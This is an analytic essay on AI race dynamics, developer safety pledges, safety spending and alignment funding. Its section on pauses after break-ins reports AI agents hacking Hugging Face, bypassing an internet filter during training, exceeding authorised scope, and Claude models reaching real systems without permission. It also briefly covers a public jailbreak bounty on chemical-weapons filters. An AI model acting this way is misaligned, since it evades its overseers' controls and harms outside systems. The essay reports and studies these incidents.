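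The prize accounts for less of the gap when the danger is smaller. Gan repeats the calculation for a scenario in which racing carries a 25% risk. Developers then want the hazard to fall by 1.7 percentage points in return for a month's delay, and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. Removing the prize closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second, an average of 44%.

### What the figures rest on

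These figures are scenario assumptions and their consequences, not forecasts. The 75% risk, the 18 months and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers use half their computing for capability research, and works out how strong the prize would have to be to make them do so, so the paper can't show that the prize is that strong. It does show that impatience and the shared danger are too weak to explain such a fast race in this scenario.

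The method fails for some inputs. If the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes developers settle on the assumed 50%. The same is true if the full-speed risk is below about 12%, because waiting then prevents so little harm that developers would go faster than assumed even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%, although those estimates don't assume a rapid takeoff.

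The model also leaves out revenue from customers. It assumes that computing power used to serve them earns nothing, so a developer loses no revenue by moving it into research. Counting that revenue would give developers a reason to do less research and serve more customers. But most of Anthropic's recent revenue came from models less than six months old, which is a reason to keep developing new ones. Gan's calculation can't show which effect is larger.

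### More developers, or one careful developer

In Gan's model, an additional developer makes each of the others race harder, because there is one more rival to take the prize from and each company's share of the total danger is smaller. The hazard reduction that a developer wants in return for a month's delay rises from 5.0 percentage points with two developers to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four.

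This assumes that, at a given research share, the industry's total danger doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, developers may do less research as their number grows. In every case Gan calculates, total risk still rises as the number of developers grows from one to five. According to Gan's summary, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts more of it towards speed. Their result differs from Gan's, in which each newcomer brings its own computing power, but both suggest that a fragmented industry is more dangerous.

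One developer's restraint achieves fairly little on its own. If one of Gan's three developers cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would bring if all three followed it. A developer that cuts its research to 10% achieves a similar fraction but gives up much of its chance at the prize, so a promise to slow down is hard to keep unless it also binds the others.

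Publishing everything would have the same effect as the common rule. If all developers released their capability findings at once, none could get ahead, because each company's research would speed up all of them and endanger all of them equally. Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private. Publication also helps foreign rivals, an effect the model doesn't include.

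### When self-interest is enough

In Gan's model, each developer picks one research share for the whole period, so developers can't react to each other over time. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can see each other's actions and change speed at any moment. It finds that self-interested firms may hold back without any outside rule if the shared danger is high enough.

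Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparedness, advances at a constant speed g, less than 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the more capable firm passes the threshold. At full speed, a firm's progress raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β.

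As an illustration, suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, g is one half, and the yearly hazard is the same at any distance beyond the threshold. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both keep level with the threshold. Racing together therefore adds 5 percentage points to yearly profit growth, which is (1 − g)(α − β), and it isn't worth the danger if the yearly hazard is higher than 5%.

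If a firm's rival will race whatever happens, the firm gives up half of its own 20% by slowing to the threshold's speed, which is 10% a year, or (1 − g)α. A leading firm in this position slows down only if the hazard exceeds 10%. The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. In the table, an outcome is stable if neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone.

| Yearly hazard beyond the threshold | Stable outcomes |
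|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing is stable, and permanent pacing is not |
| 5% to 10% | Both racing and pacing are stable |
| Above 10% | Pacing is stable, and constant racing is not |

In the middle region, whether the firms pace or race depends on what each expects the other to do. If the hazard is 6% and firms discount future profits by 30% a year, pacing is worth 4 times a firm's current yearly profit and racing about 3.85 times. Both firms would rather pace, but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone. They can keep pacing if each does so for as long as the other does, and races permanently once the other starts racing.

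Firms are more likely to pace themselves, keeping their technology level with the safety threshold, when safety research moves faster, the danger is greater or their owners are more patient. Faster safety research lets them stay level while giving up less growth. But if their technology starts far beyond the threshold, they may have to give up so much by waiting for safety to catch up that they race on.

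### Hidden capabilities

A firm can respond only to what it sees, and developers often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival doesn't know about the capability. A firm that secretly races during this delay gains a lead before the other can respond.

Pacing fails with any delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, can survive any delay if it is above the upper cutoff, and survives in between only if the delay is short enough. With the illustrative numbers, the formula allows a delay of about ten and a half months at a hazard of 6%. At 9% it allows about six years, because the firms have much more to lose from a race.

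In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information about rivals makes the industry safer, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it can increase the danger, because the two models differ in timing. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so a team that learns it is behind can only cut its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond later if a rival accelerates, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from accelerating.

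### Why the two papers disagree

Gan finds a strong incentive to race even at a 75% risk of catastrophe, while Fudenberg and Koh find that high danger can stop a race. Most of the disagreement comes from the papers' different assumptions about competition. In Gan's model, developers compete for a prize that depends on when they finish. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits continuously and the race has no endpoint, so a firm that waits loses some profit rather than a single decisive reward.

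The papers also differ on how much one company can reduce the danger by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable firm's technology is dangerous, so a leader that slows to the speed at which the threshold moves removes the risk until its rival catches up. In Gan's model, every company's systems are dangerous, so a company that slows down does not reduce the danger from its rivals' systems.

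The gap is partly due to method. Gan assumes that developers race at a certain speed and calculates the prize that would explain it, so high danger in the scenario implies a large prize. Fudenberg and Koh fix the rewards first and work out what the firms would do. With Gan's prize held constant, his developers would also slow down if waiting avoided more months of danger.

Neither paper measures the facts that would show which is closer to the truth. If customers switch easily between models and each developer can see what the others are building, Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit better. If the first company to automate its own research could stay ahead for good, that lead would be much like Gan's prize. A company that thinks the risk is small will act as if it were in the lowest region of the table, even if the risk is large.

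### Audits without a speed limit

In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord wouldn't slow the race in his model, because each developer would still gain as much by going faster.

Audits might reduce risk by making developers do more safety work. Gan tests this by raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. But developers also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the maximum possible when 25% goes to safety, and this offsets part of the benefit. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share would reduce the risk to 4%.

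More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it yielded 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed. But the developers in Gan's model respond by raising their research share to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements he tests, this response cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. The model may overstate the response because it lets developers take the extra computing from customers without losing revenue.

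An audit could affect how fast developers move if rivals learned from it how far each had got. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside a company could provide this information by tracking its unreleased models. Rivals would then notice a secret acceleration sooner, which would make pacing easier to sustain. The White House accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. A confidential audit of safety procedures might improve those procedures without giving rivals any more reason to trust each other.

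### Racing for two pounds

All these results depend on assumptions about how competitors behave, and little direct evidence exists to test them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online, asked them to run rival technology companies, and analysed the choices of 338 participants.

In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps. They also earned a small payment, shown here in units worth two pence each.

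| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, or £2, and tied players split the prize. Winners, but not losers, could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of this was the winner's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

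From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time, whether their maximum risk was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that the 90% group would be more careful. They had also predicted that a person's general willingness to gamble would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but the results did not support this either. The payoffs may explain why. Against a rival who plays Safe for nine rounds, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize and carries only a 10% chance of a setback, even in the 90% group. On average it earns about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying Safe.

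Participants with a maximum risk of 10% chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation. This group was added later and contained a much larger proportion of South Africans than the 60% group, so the lower risk may not be the only cause of the difference.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. In their fullest analyses, a participant who had just played Safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. In a separate analysis that allows for lasting differences between pairs, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the result is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent reaction to rivals may therefore come from pairs that took more risks throughout.

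The evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by 26% in one of the full analyses (p = 0.048) and by 21% in the other (p = 0.113). But players who had just chosen Unsafe were somewhat more likely to choose it again if they were ahead, according to the estimates.

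A game with a £2 prize can show whether simple incentives are enough to make people take risks, even when they have no company or career to protect. It can't show how much risk a developer would take with billions of dollars, its reputation and possible lawsuits at stake. Every participant in this experiment had a rival, so it also can't show whether competition made people less careful. Setbacks harmed only the winner, so it doesn't test whether people neglect a danger they share with others.

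Language models can play the same game far more cheaply, but so far they are a poor substitute for human participants. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in races with two to five players. Some recalled the rules well but had trouble tracking the race or calculating their expected payoff. Describing the same game differently could also change what they did. Adding competitors had no consistent effect across the models, and Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

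## What developers have done when safety cost them money

Developers' conduct is better evidence than a game with a £2 prize, but it is harder to interpret. A company may give up revenue for safety because it believes in the cause, or because it wants to protect its reputation, avoid lawsuits or keep its staff. If it breaks a promise, it may have given in to competition or decided that the promise was a bad one.

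### OpenAI's promised fifth

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023, not a fifth of what it acquired later. If the company had secured 100 units by 2023 and 400 by the end of the four years, it would have owed the team 20 of the 400, or 5%. The announcement also gave no yearly schedule, so outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI was on course to keep the promise.

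Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024), that the team had never received close to the promised 20%. Unnamed sources told him that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

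On this account, OpenAI thought the chips were worth more in its products and new models. The decision immediately hurt the researchers, and it may also hurt anyone who would have benefited from their work. Internal politics may also have played a part. Sutskever, the team's most senior member, had lost much of his influence after he voted in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. OpenAI said it would continue the work across its other research groups. It faced no formal penalty for breaking the pledge, but it lost Leike, who joined Anthropic.

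### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding which safeguards they need. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

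There is a reasonable case for the clause. If a dangerous capability is already on sale elsewhere, a strict safeguard at OpenAI may drive customers away without preventing much harm. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and staying more careful than the least careful company gets easier as that company's safeguards weaken. If several developers adopted the same clause, each could treat another's loosening of safeguards as a reason to loosen its own.

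A conditional promise can also help keep rivals careful, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, provided that companies can see each other's conduct. It is easier to see how a rival handles a released product than how it handles a model in training.

Anthropic made a stronger promise in 2023. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pause the training of more capable models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. Pausing was the default, but the policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, and in a 2024 revision Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if a careless rival had already created a serious risk.

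Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that default. According to the blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the company replaced it with a roadmap of nonbinding goals, regular risk reports, and outside expert review in certain cases. Some safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

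Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make "unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that a company that pauses alone lets others take the lead in AI development. This is a serious argument, because in Gan's model of the race, a developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing is costly. The company wasn't short of money either, since it raised $30 billion in the month it changed the policy.

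Anthropic has since argued for shared restraint. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Tech Trenches points out in *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* that Anthropic would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Amodei asked for government regulation and a broader slowdown. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax". Altman and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own.

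A developer could sincerely hold Amodei's position. Like the racing developers in Gan's model, it may welcome a delay that binds everyone but refuse to slow down first. But a developer with no wish to slow down could make the same proposal, because it would give up nothing unless the others agreed.

### Pauses after the break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), in August the company paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it allowed to restart on 28 August.

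A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent in training had bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then announced a pause on training, evaluating or otherwise running its most capable models with tools, such as a web browser. The company said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

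It is unclear whether the September pause has ended. After Anthropic's share filing in late October, thezvi was already looking ahead to version 6.2 of Astra, OpenAI's leading model. This suggests outsiders expected development to continue, but it doesn't confirm that OpenAI had restarted training.

OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Altman had signalled that OpenAI would hold off on its share listing because of growing safety risks.

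The delay hurt OpenAI more than its customers, who had to wait for a better model. OpenAI's products were held up, and rivals could take sales from it. If OpenAI's revenue depends on new models as heavily as Anthropic's does, even a short delay is expensive.

These decisions are evidence that a leading developer will stop work after a visible failure, but much weaker evidence that it cares about outsiders. Self-interest is also a reason to stop, because a model that goes beyond its instructions is a faulty product and the next company it breaks into may sue. New information alone can also explain a change in behaviour. In the running example, suppose a developer that bears a fifth of the harm learns that its accident probability without alignment work is 20%, not 10% as it had believed. It raises its spending from $69 million to $139 million without caring any more about other people than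 before.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached real computer systems without permission because an outside tester had set up the test environment wrongly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another incident from its own work. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations, paused its riskier training environments (simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error) for several weeks, and took about 150 engineers off product work. Those engineers made up roughly 3% of the 5,300 people it employed at the end of September.

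The company changed its explanation of the hacking. It had told Congress that the hacking was "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later withdrew that statement. In its August post, it blamed poor operational security and also two faults in the models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A misconfiguration would have required better test procedures, but faults in the models require more alignment work, which costs more and takes longer.

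### Restraint before an accident

A developer that holds back before anything has gone wrong gives stronger evidence that it cares about safety, because it isn't trying to contain a scandal. Amodei claims that Anthropic has done this several times, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had criticised the company. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the reply.

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then it offered them only to selected partners, who used them to find and fix weaknesses in their own defences. Amodei thinks the company probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead by waiting.

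Self-interest may explain some of the delay. If criminals had used Mythos to attack hospitals or banks, the public would have blamed Anthropic, and the partners were also potential customers. thezvi believes the choices on Amodei's list came at substantial cost, but that in several cases other legitimate considerations left the company little choice. Tech Trenches reports that the precaution failed on the day Anthropic announced the model, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get in.

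The safeguards against biological weapons are harder to explain as self-interest. Anthropic's filters block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them, according to Amodei, and competitors advertise their models as more permissive. The filters lose Anthropic sales and deprive legitimate researchers of a useful tool. Rivals would face similar lawsuits and public anger if their models helped somebody make a weapon, yet they have apparently chosen looser filters. Conviction is a plausible reason for the difference, although the account comes from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and favors his company.

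Calvin lists evidence to the contrary, including about $500 billion in computing deals, an in-house chip team, heavy spending to speed up AI research and the removal of the pause pledge. He also cites a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress that would override significant parts of state AI law. Amodei replies that the computing, chips and research are ordinary business that began before his call for a slowdown. He defends the policy changes as necessary flexibility and accepts that the company could have handled some other matters better.

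The two lists mostly concern different decisions. Anthropic has delayed or restricted particular products at some cost, but it has not given up the computing power and research that keep it among the leading developers.

### Figures for safety spending

A published budget would make these claims easier to judge, but the few available figures are hard to compare. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's research computing goes to safety. The table lists this estimate alongside OpenAI's old pledge.

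| Figure | Share of what | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (OpenAI, promised) | Computing the company had secured by July 2023 | Four years | Aligning systems much more intelligent than people |
| 6% (Anthropic, measured) | Computing used for AI research and development | One week in July 2026 | Safety work, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations |
| 12% (Anthropic, measured) | Computing used for research that AI agents carry out | The same week | The same kinds of work |

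Anthropic calls its estimates conservative. When work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Measuring computing use also misses some of the safety effort, because safety research often relies more on people than on large training runs. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

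The estimate has other limits. Its denominator excludes the computing that serves customers. If research took half of all Anthropic's computing, the safety share of the total would be 3%. The estimate also covers only one week, so it can't show a trend. That week, 13 to 20 July according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), came before Anthropic disclosed its own incidents and moved engineers.

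Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. If half of that paid for research and 6% of the research was safety work, the company spent roughly $270 million on safety computing in those six months, not counting salaries. The one-half is a guess, and the estimate changes in proportion to it.

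Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares two places a developer can get more computing for safety work. Taking it from customers reduces their service but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research does delay them, which gives safety researchers more time but also postpones the benefits to customers.

In Gan's main scenario, full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Safety work funded by customers and concentrated early lowers that risk to 51%, which is within a percentage point of the risk under the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research. A developer could therefore do much more safety work without falling behind in research, although it would have less computing power to sell. Gan assumes a regulator makes this choice, so his results don't show that a company would make it voluntarily.

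### What Anthropic told investors

In a September draft of its share prospectus, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company said it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety, but gave no figure for safety spending.

A lack of cash is a poor explanation for any shortfall in safety work. At the end of June, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and another $19.3 billion in short-term investments. Computing power and experienced researchers are scarcer, and any hour of either used for safety can't be used for the next model.

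Anthropic also told investors why it can't easily slow down. As thezvi reads the prospectus, the company plans to build AI that improves its own successors, and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. It will accept outside evaluators inside the company even if its rivals don't, but it wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* reports that Anthropic also argued in the filing that making AI safer requires making it more powerful. If that is right, a company that falls behind also loses some of its ability to do safety research. The argument is convenient for a company that sells powerful models, and it doesn't specify how much capability the research needs.

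Long-term contracts make stopping more expensive. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, or roughly $1 billion a week if spread evenly, and it can't cancel most of the deals. Pausing only research would waste part of this money, because the company could still use the computers to serve customers. If it had to withdraw its products as well, it would still have to pay the bills.

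Anthropic expects to lose money if safety fails, even at another company. According to the San Antonio broadcaster KSAT, Anthropic warned that its own models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, and that a serious incident at any frontier developer could set off a public backlash against the whole industry.

This shared reputation gives each company a reason to want its rivals to be careful. It gives each company a weaker reason to spend on its own safety work, because competitors share the protection without paying for it. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company wants investors to finance "a race to more autonomous AI" even though it admits that its safety work may not keep up.

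### Who can hold a company to its word

Companies can try to make their promises more credible with a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise expensive or impossible to break. In the running example, suppose a developer that bears a fifth of the harm promises to spend $230 million a year on alignment work. It could save $81 million a year by cutting spending to the level it prefers. If a race then begins in which each million dollars of safety work costs another million in lost profit, breaking the promise saves about $280 million, so a penalty that was large enough to deter the developer before the race may no longer be enough.

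Anthropic's main safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described the founders' plan to cede control of the board to experts with only a limited financial interest in the company. The New Republic reports that the trust now has five trustees with no financial stake, who can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic does not expect the trustees to manage the company day to day.

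The founders have also kept a great deal of power. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, they jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the company sells. The founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The employees' special votes come almost entirely from shares they have pledged to charity. thezvi expects the trustees to run the company only after enough founders have left, and regards the trust as a body for good governance, not AI safety.

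Public investors will have little say in how Anthropic is run. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that they must trust the founders. This arrangement could help safety, since shareholders who want faster growth can't vote out a cautious management. It may also cost the founders money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors could value the shares less because of the company's public benefit duty.

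Anthropic's governance structure protects its founders from shareholders, but most of the pressure described here comes from competitors and customers. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Neither has a long-term contract, and voting rules can't stop them from leaving for a faster rival. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge even though the trust already existed.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a board can have formal control of a company and still be unable to enforce its decisions. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had not accused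 him of neglecting safety, so the episode is not a direct test of whether a board can put safety ahead of profit. Still, a board that hopes to stop a profitable but dangerous project would need the staff to accept its decision.

### Whether rivals follow

Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the frontier with a theory he calls the "race to the top". He argues that Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that a leading company can build AI responsibly. If he is right, restraint costs the company less than it seems, because rivals come under pressure to match it. On this theory, rivals will copy a practice and keep it when it becomes expensive.

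Safety frameworks spread among developers, but commitments to stop weakened. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with the Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. OpenAI later added a clause saying it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The companies kept the testing and reporting, which are cheaper than stopping.

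Developers are becoming more transparent, for now. A day before Anthropic published its measurements, OpenAI said it would start reporting regularly on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman also promised to match Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators. Both commitments are too recent to have been tested by an embarrassing finding that threatened a profitable release.

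Developers may have converged for reasons other than Anthropic's example. In 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, OpenAI held back its GPT-2 language model as too dangerous to release. By 2026, several companies had models capable of serious cyberattacks, which gave each a reason to be cautious. Customer demand may also contribute to the convergence. In Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei attributes Anthropic's commercial success to businesses' demand for models they can easily control and understand. Rivals would copy these features if they sell, whether or not they admire Anthropic.

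Fewer companies have copied the costlier practices on Amodei's list. He believes Anthropic is still the only frontier company that refuses to sell to businesses under Chinese control, including those that operate through other countries. Its strict biological filters have given competitors a selling point.

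## Contracts and outside funds that pay for alignment work

A customer who wants more alignment work than a developer would otherwise do can pay for it through a contract. But a court can enforce only terms that are verifiable, meaning an outsider can establish whether the developer met them. Time sheets can show that a team spent 5,000 hours attacking a model to find its faults, but nobody can yet prove that the model won't deceive its users next year. Customers therefore pay for proxies, such as hours of work, computing power, test scores or published papers.

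Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) notes that contracts between people are usually incomplete, and compares them to the reward functions of AI systems (the scoring rules that guide training), which leave out much of what people value. According to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), a complete contract with an AI system would need to specify the right action and the right reward for every possible input and output, and there are far too many to list. A customer therefore can't fully specify what the developer should do, and the developer in turn can't fully specify what the model should do.

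### Why paying for test scores can backfire

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out how to pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose a customer pays a safety team a flat fee for 100 days of work. The team doesn't mind how it divides its time, so it agrees to the customer's request to spend 50 days improving the model's score on an alignment benchmark and 50 days looking for failures that no benchmark covers. Then the customer adds a bonus for the benchmark score. The team now earns more for each day it moves to the benchmark and has no reason to keep looking for other failures, so even a small bonus leads it to spend all 100 days on the benchmark.

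Most teams would move only some of their time. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is then

b = (v₁ − k·v₂) / (1 + R)

Here v₁ is the value to the customer of one more unit of measured work, v₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and k is the amount of unmeasured work the team drops for each extra unit of measured work. R reflects the cost of making the team's income uncertain and is larger when the score depends more on luck. Suppose v₁ is $3,000, v₂ is $5,000 and R is 0.25. If the two tasks don't compete for time, k is 0 and the best bonus is $2,400. If k is 0.4, the best bonus falls to $800, and if k is 0.6, the best bonus is zero.

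The result doesn't rule out strong incentives. If work on the benchmark also helps the team find new failures, k is negative and the best bonus is higher. Holmström and Milgrom also show why an employer may want to separate the tasks, for example by paying one team for benchmark scores and giving another a salary to search for unknown failures. A flat fee works only if people will do a reasonable job without a bonus. A contractor that would do nothing for a flat fee may be worth paying by test score, even if the test covers only half of what matters.

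### Paying for work or for results

Funders can pay researchers for their work or only for success. The table compares the usual arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who writes the test | Who bears the risk of failure | When money moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The funder's reviewers judge a plan | Funder | During the work |
| Free computing power | The funder approves a technical request | Funder | During the work |
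| Commissioned research | The buyer specifies a report, tool or experiment | Buyer if it pays by the hour, contractor if the price is fixed | At agreed milestones |
| Prize | The sponsor sets the rules and chooses judges | Entrants | After judging |
| Bounty | The sponsor defines a fault for people to find | The people searching | After the sponsor confirms the fault |
| Advance purchase commitment | The sponsor specifies a product that doesn't exist yet | The product's developer | When somebody delivers it |

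Suppose the $50 million training method from the first section has an 80% chance of working. A grant costs the fund $50 million whether or not the method works. A research group would need a prize of at least $62.5 million to break even on average, and a prize of that size would also cost the fund $50 million on average. But a group that privately thinks its chance is only 20% would take the grant and not try for the prize, because it would expect to win just $12.5 million on average.

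This advantage depends on the test being hard to cheat. Suppose another group can spend $5 million on a useless method that has a one-in-five chance of passing, which is all it was designed to do. The group's expected payout is $12.5 million, so cheating is profitable. A prize also requires researchers to raise $50 million before they earn anything, which rules out most universities.

Advance purchase commitments have worked for vaccines. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The sponsors could specify which strains a vaccine had to cover, and regulators already knew how to test whether it was safe and effective. An alignment fund would have to specify a solution before anyone knew what one looked like. It could more easily commit to buying a narrow tool, such as software that detects when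 an agent tries to leave its test environment, than an aligned model.

### What two contests bought

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a prize contest on what it called eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training a model to report the information it has even when a more convenient answer would satisfy the people checking it. Entrants proposed training strategies, and the center's researchers looked for a situation in which each strategy would fail. They received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave another 24 entrants $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem, so the prizes went to promising ideas, and in many cases the contest was the center's first contact with people who might work on them.

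Other contests have had even smaller budgets. Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards* lists a $75,000 grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy for a contest on the shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI system that won't resist being switched off.

Bounties suit faults that the sponsor can recognise immediately. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a set of filters designed to stop Claude from helping with chemical weapons. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four got answers to all eight questions. The company paid out $55,000, or about $15 per hour of participants' time, though most participants earned nothing. Anthropic found weaknesses in its filters for far less than it would have cost to hire that many testers, but it learned only about the faults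 it had asked people to look for.

### The Alignment Project

The largest public experiment with grants is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. This was a lot of money for the field at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year.

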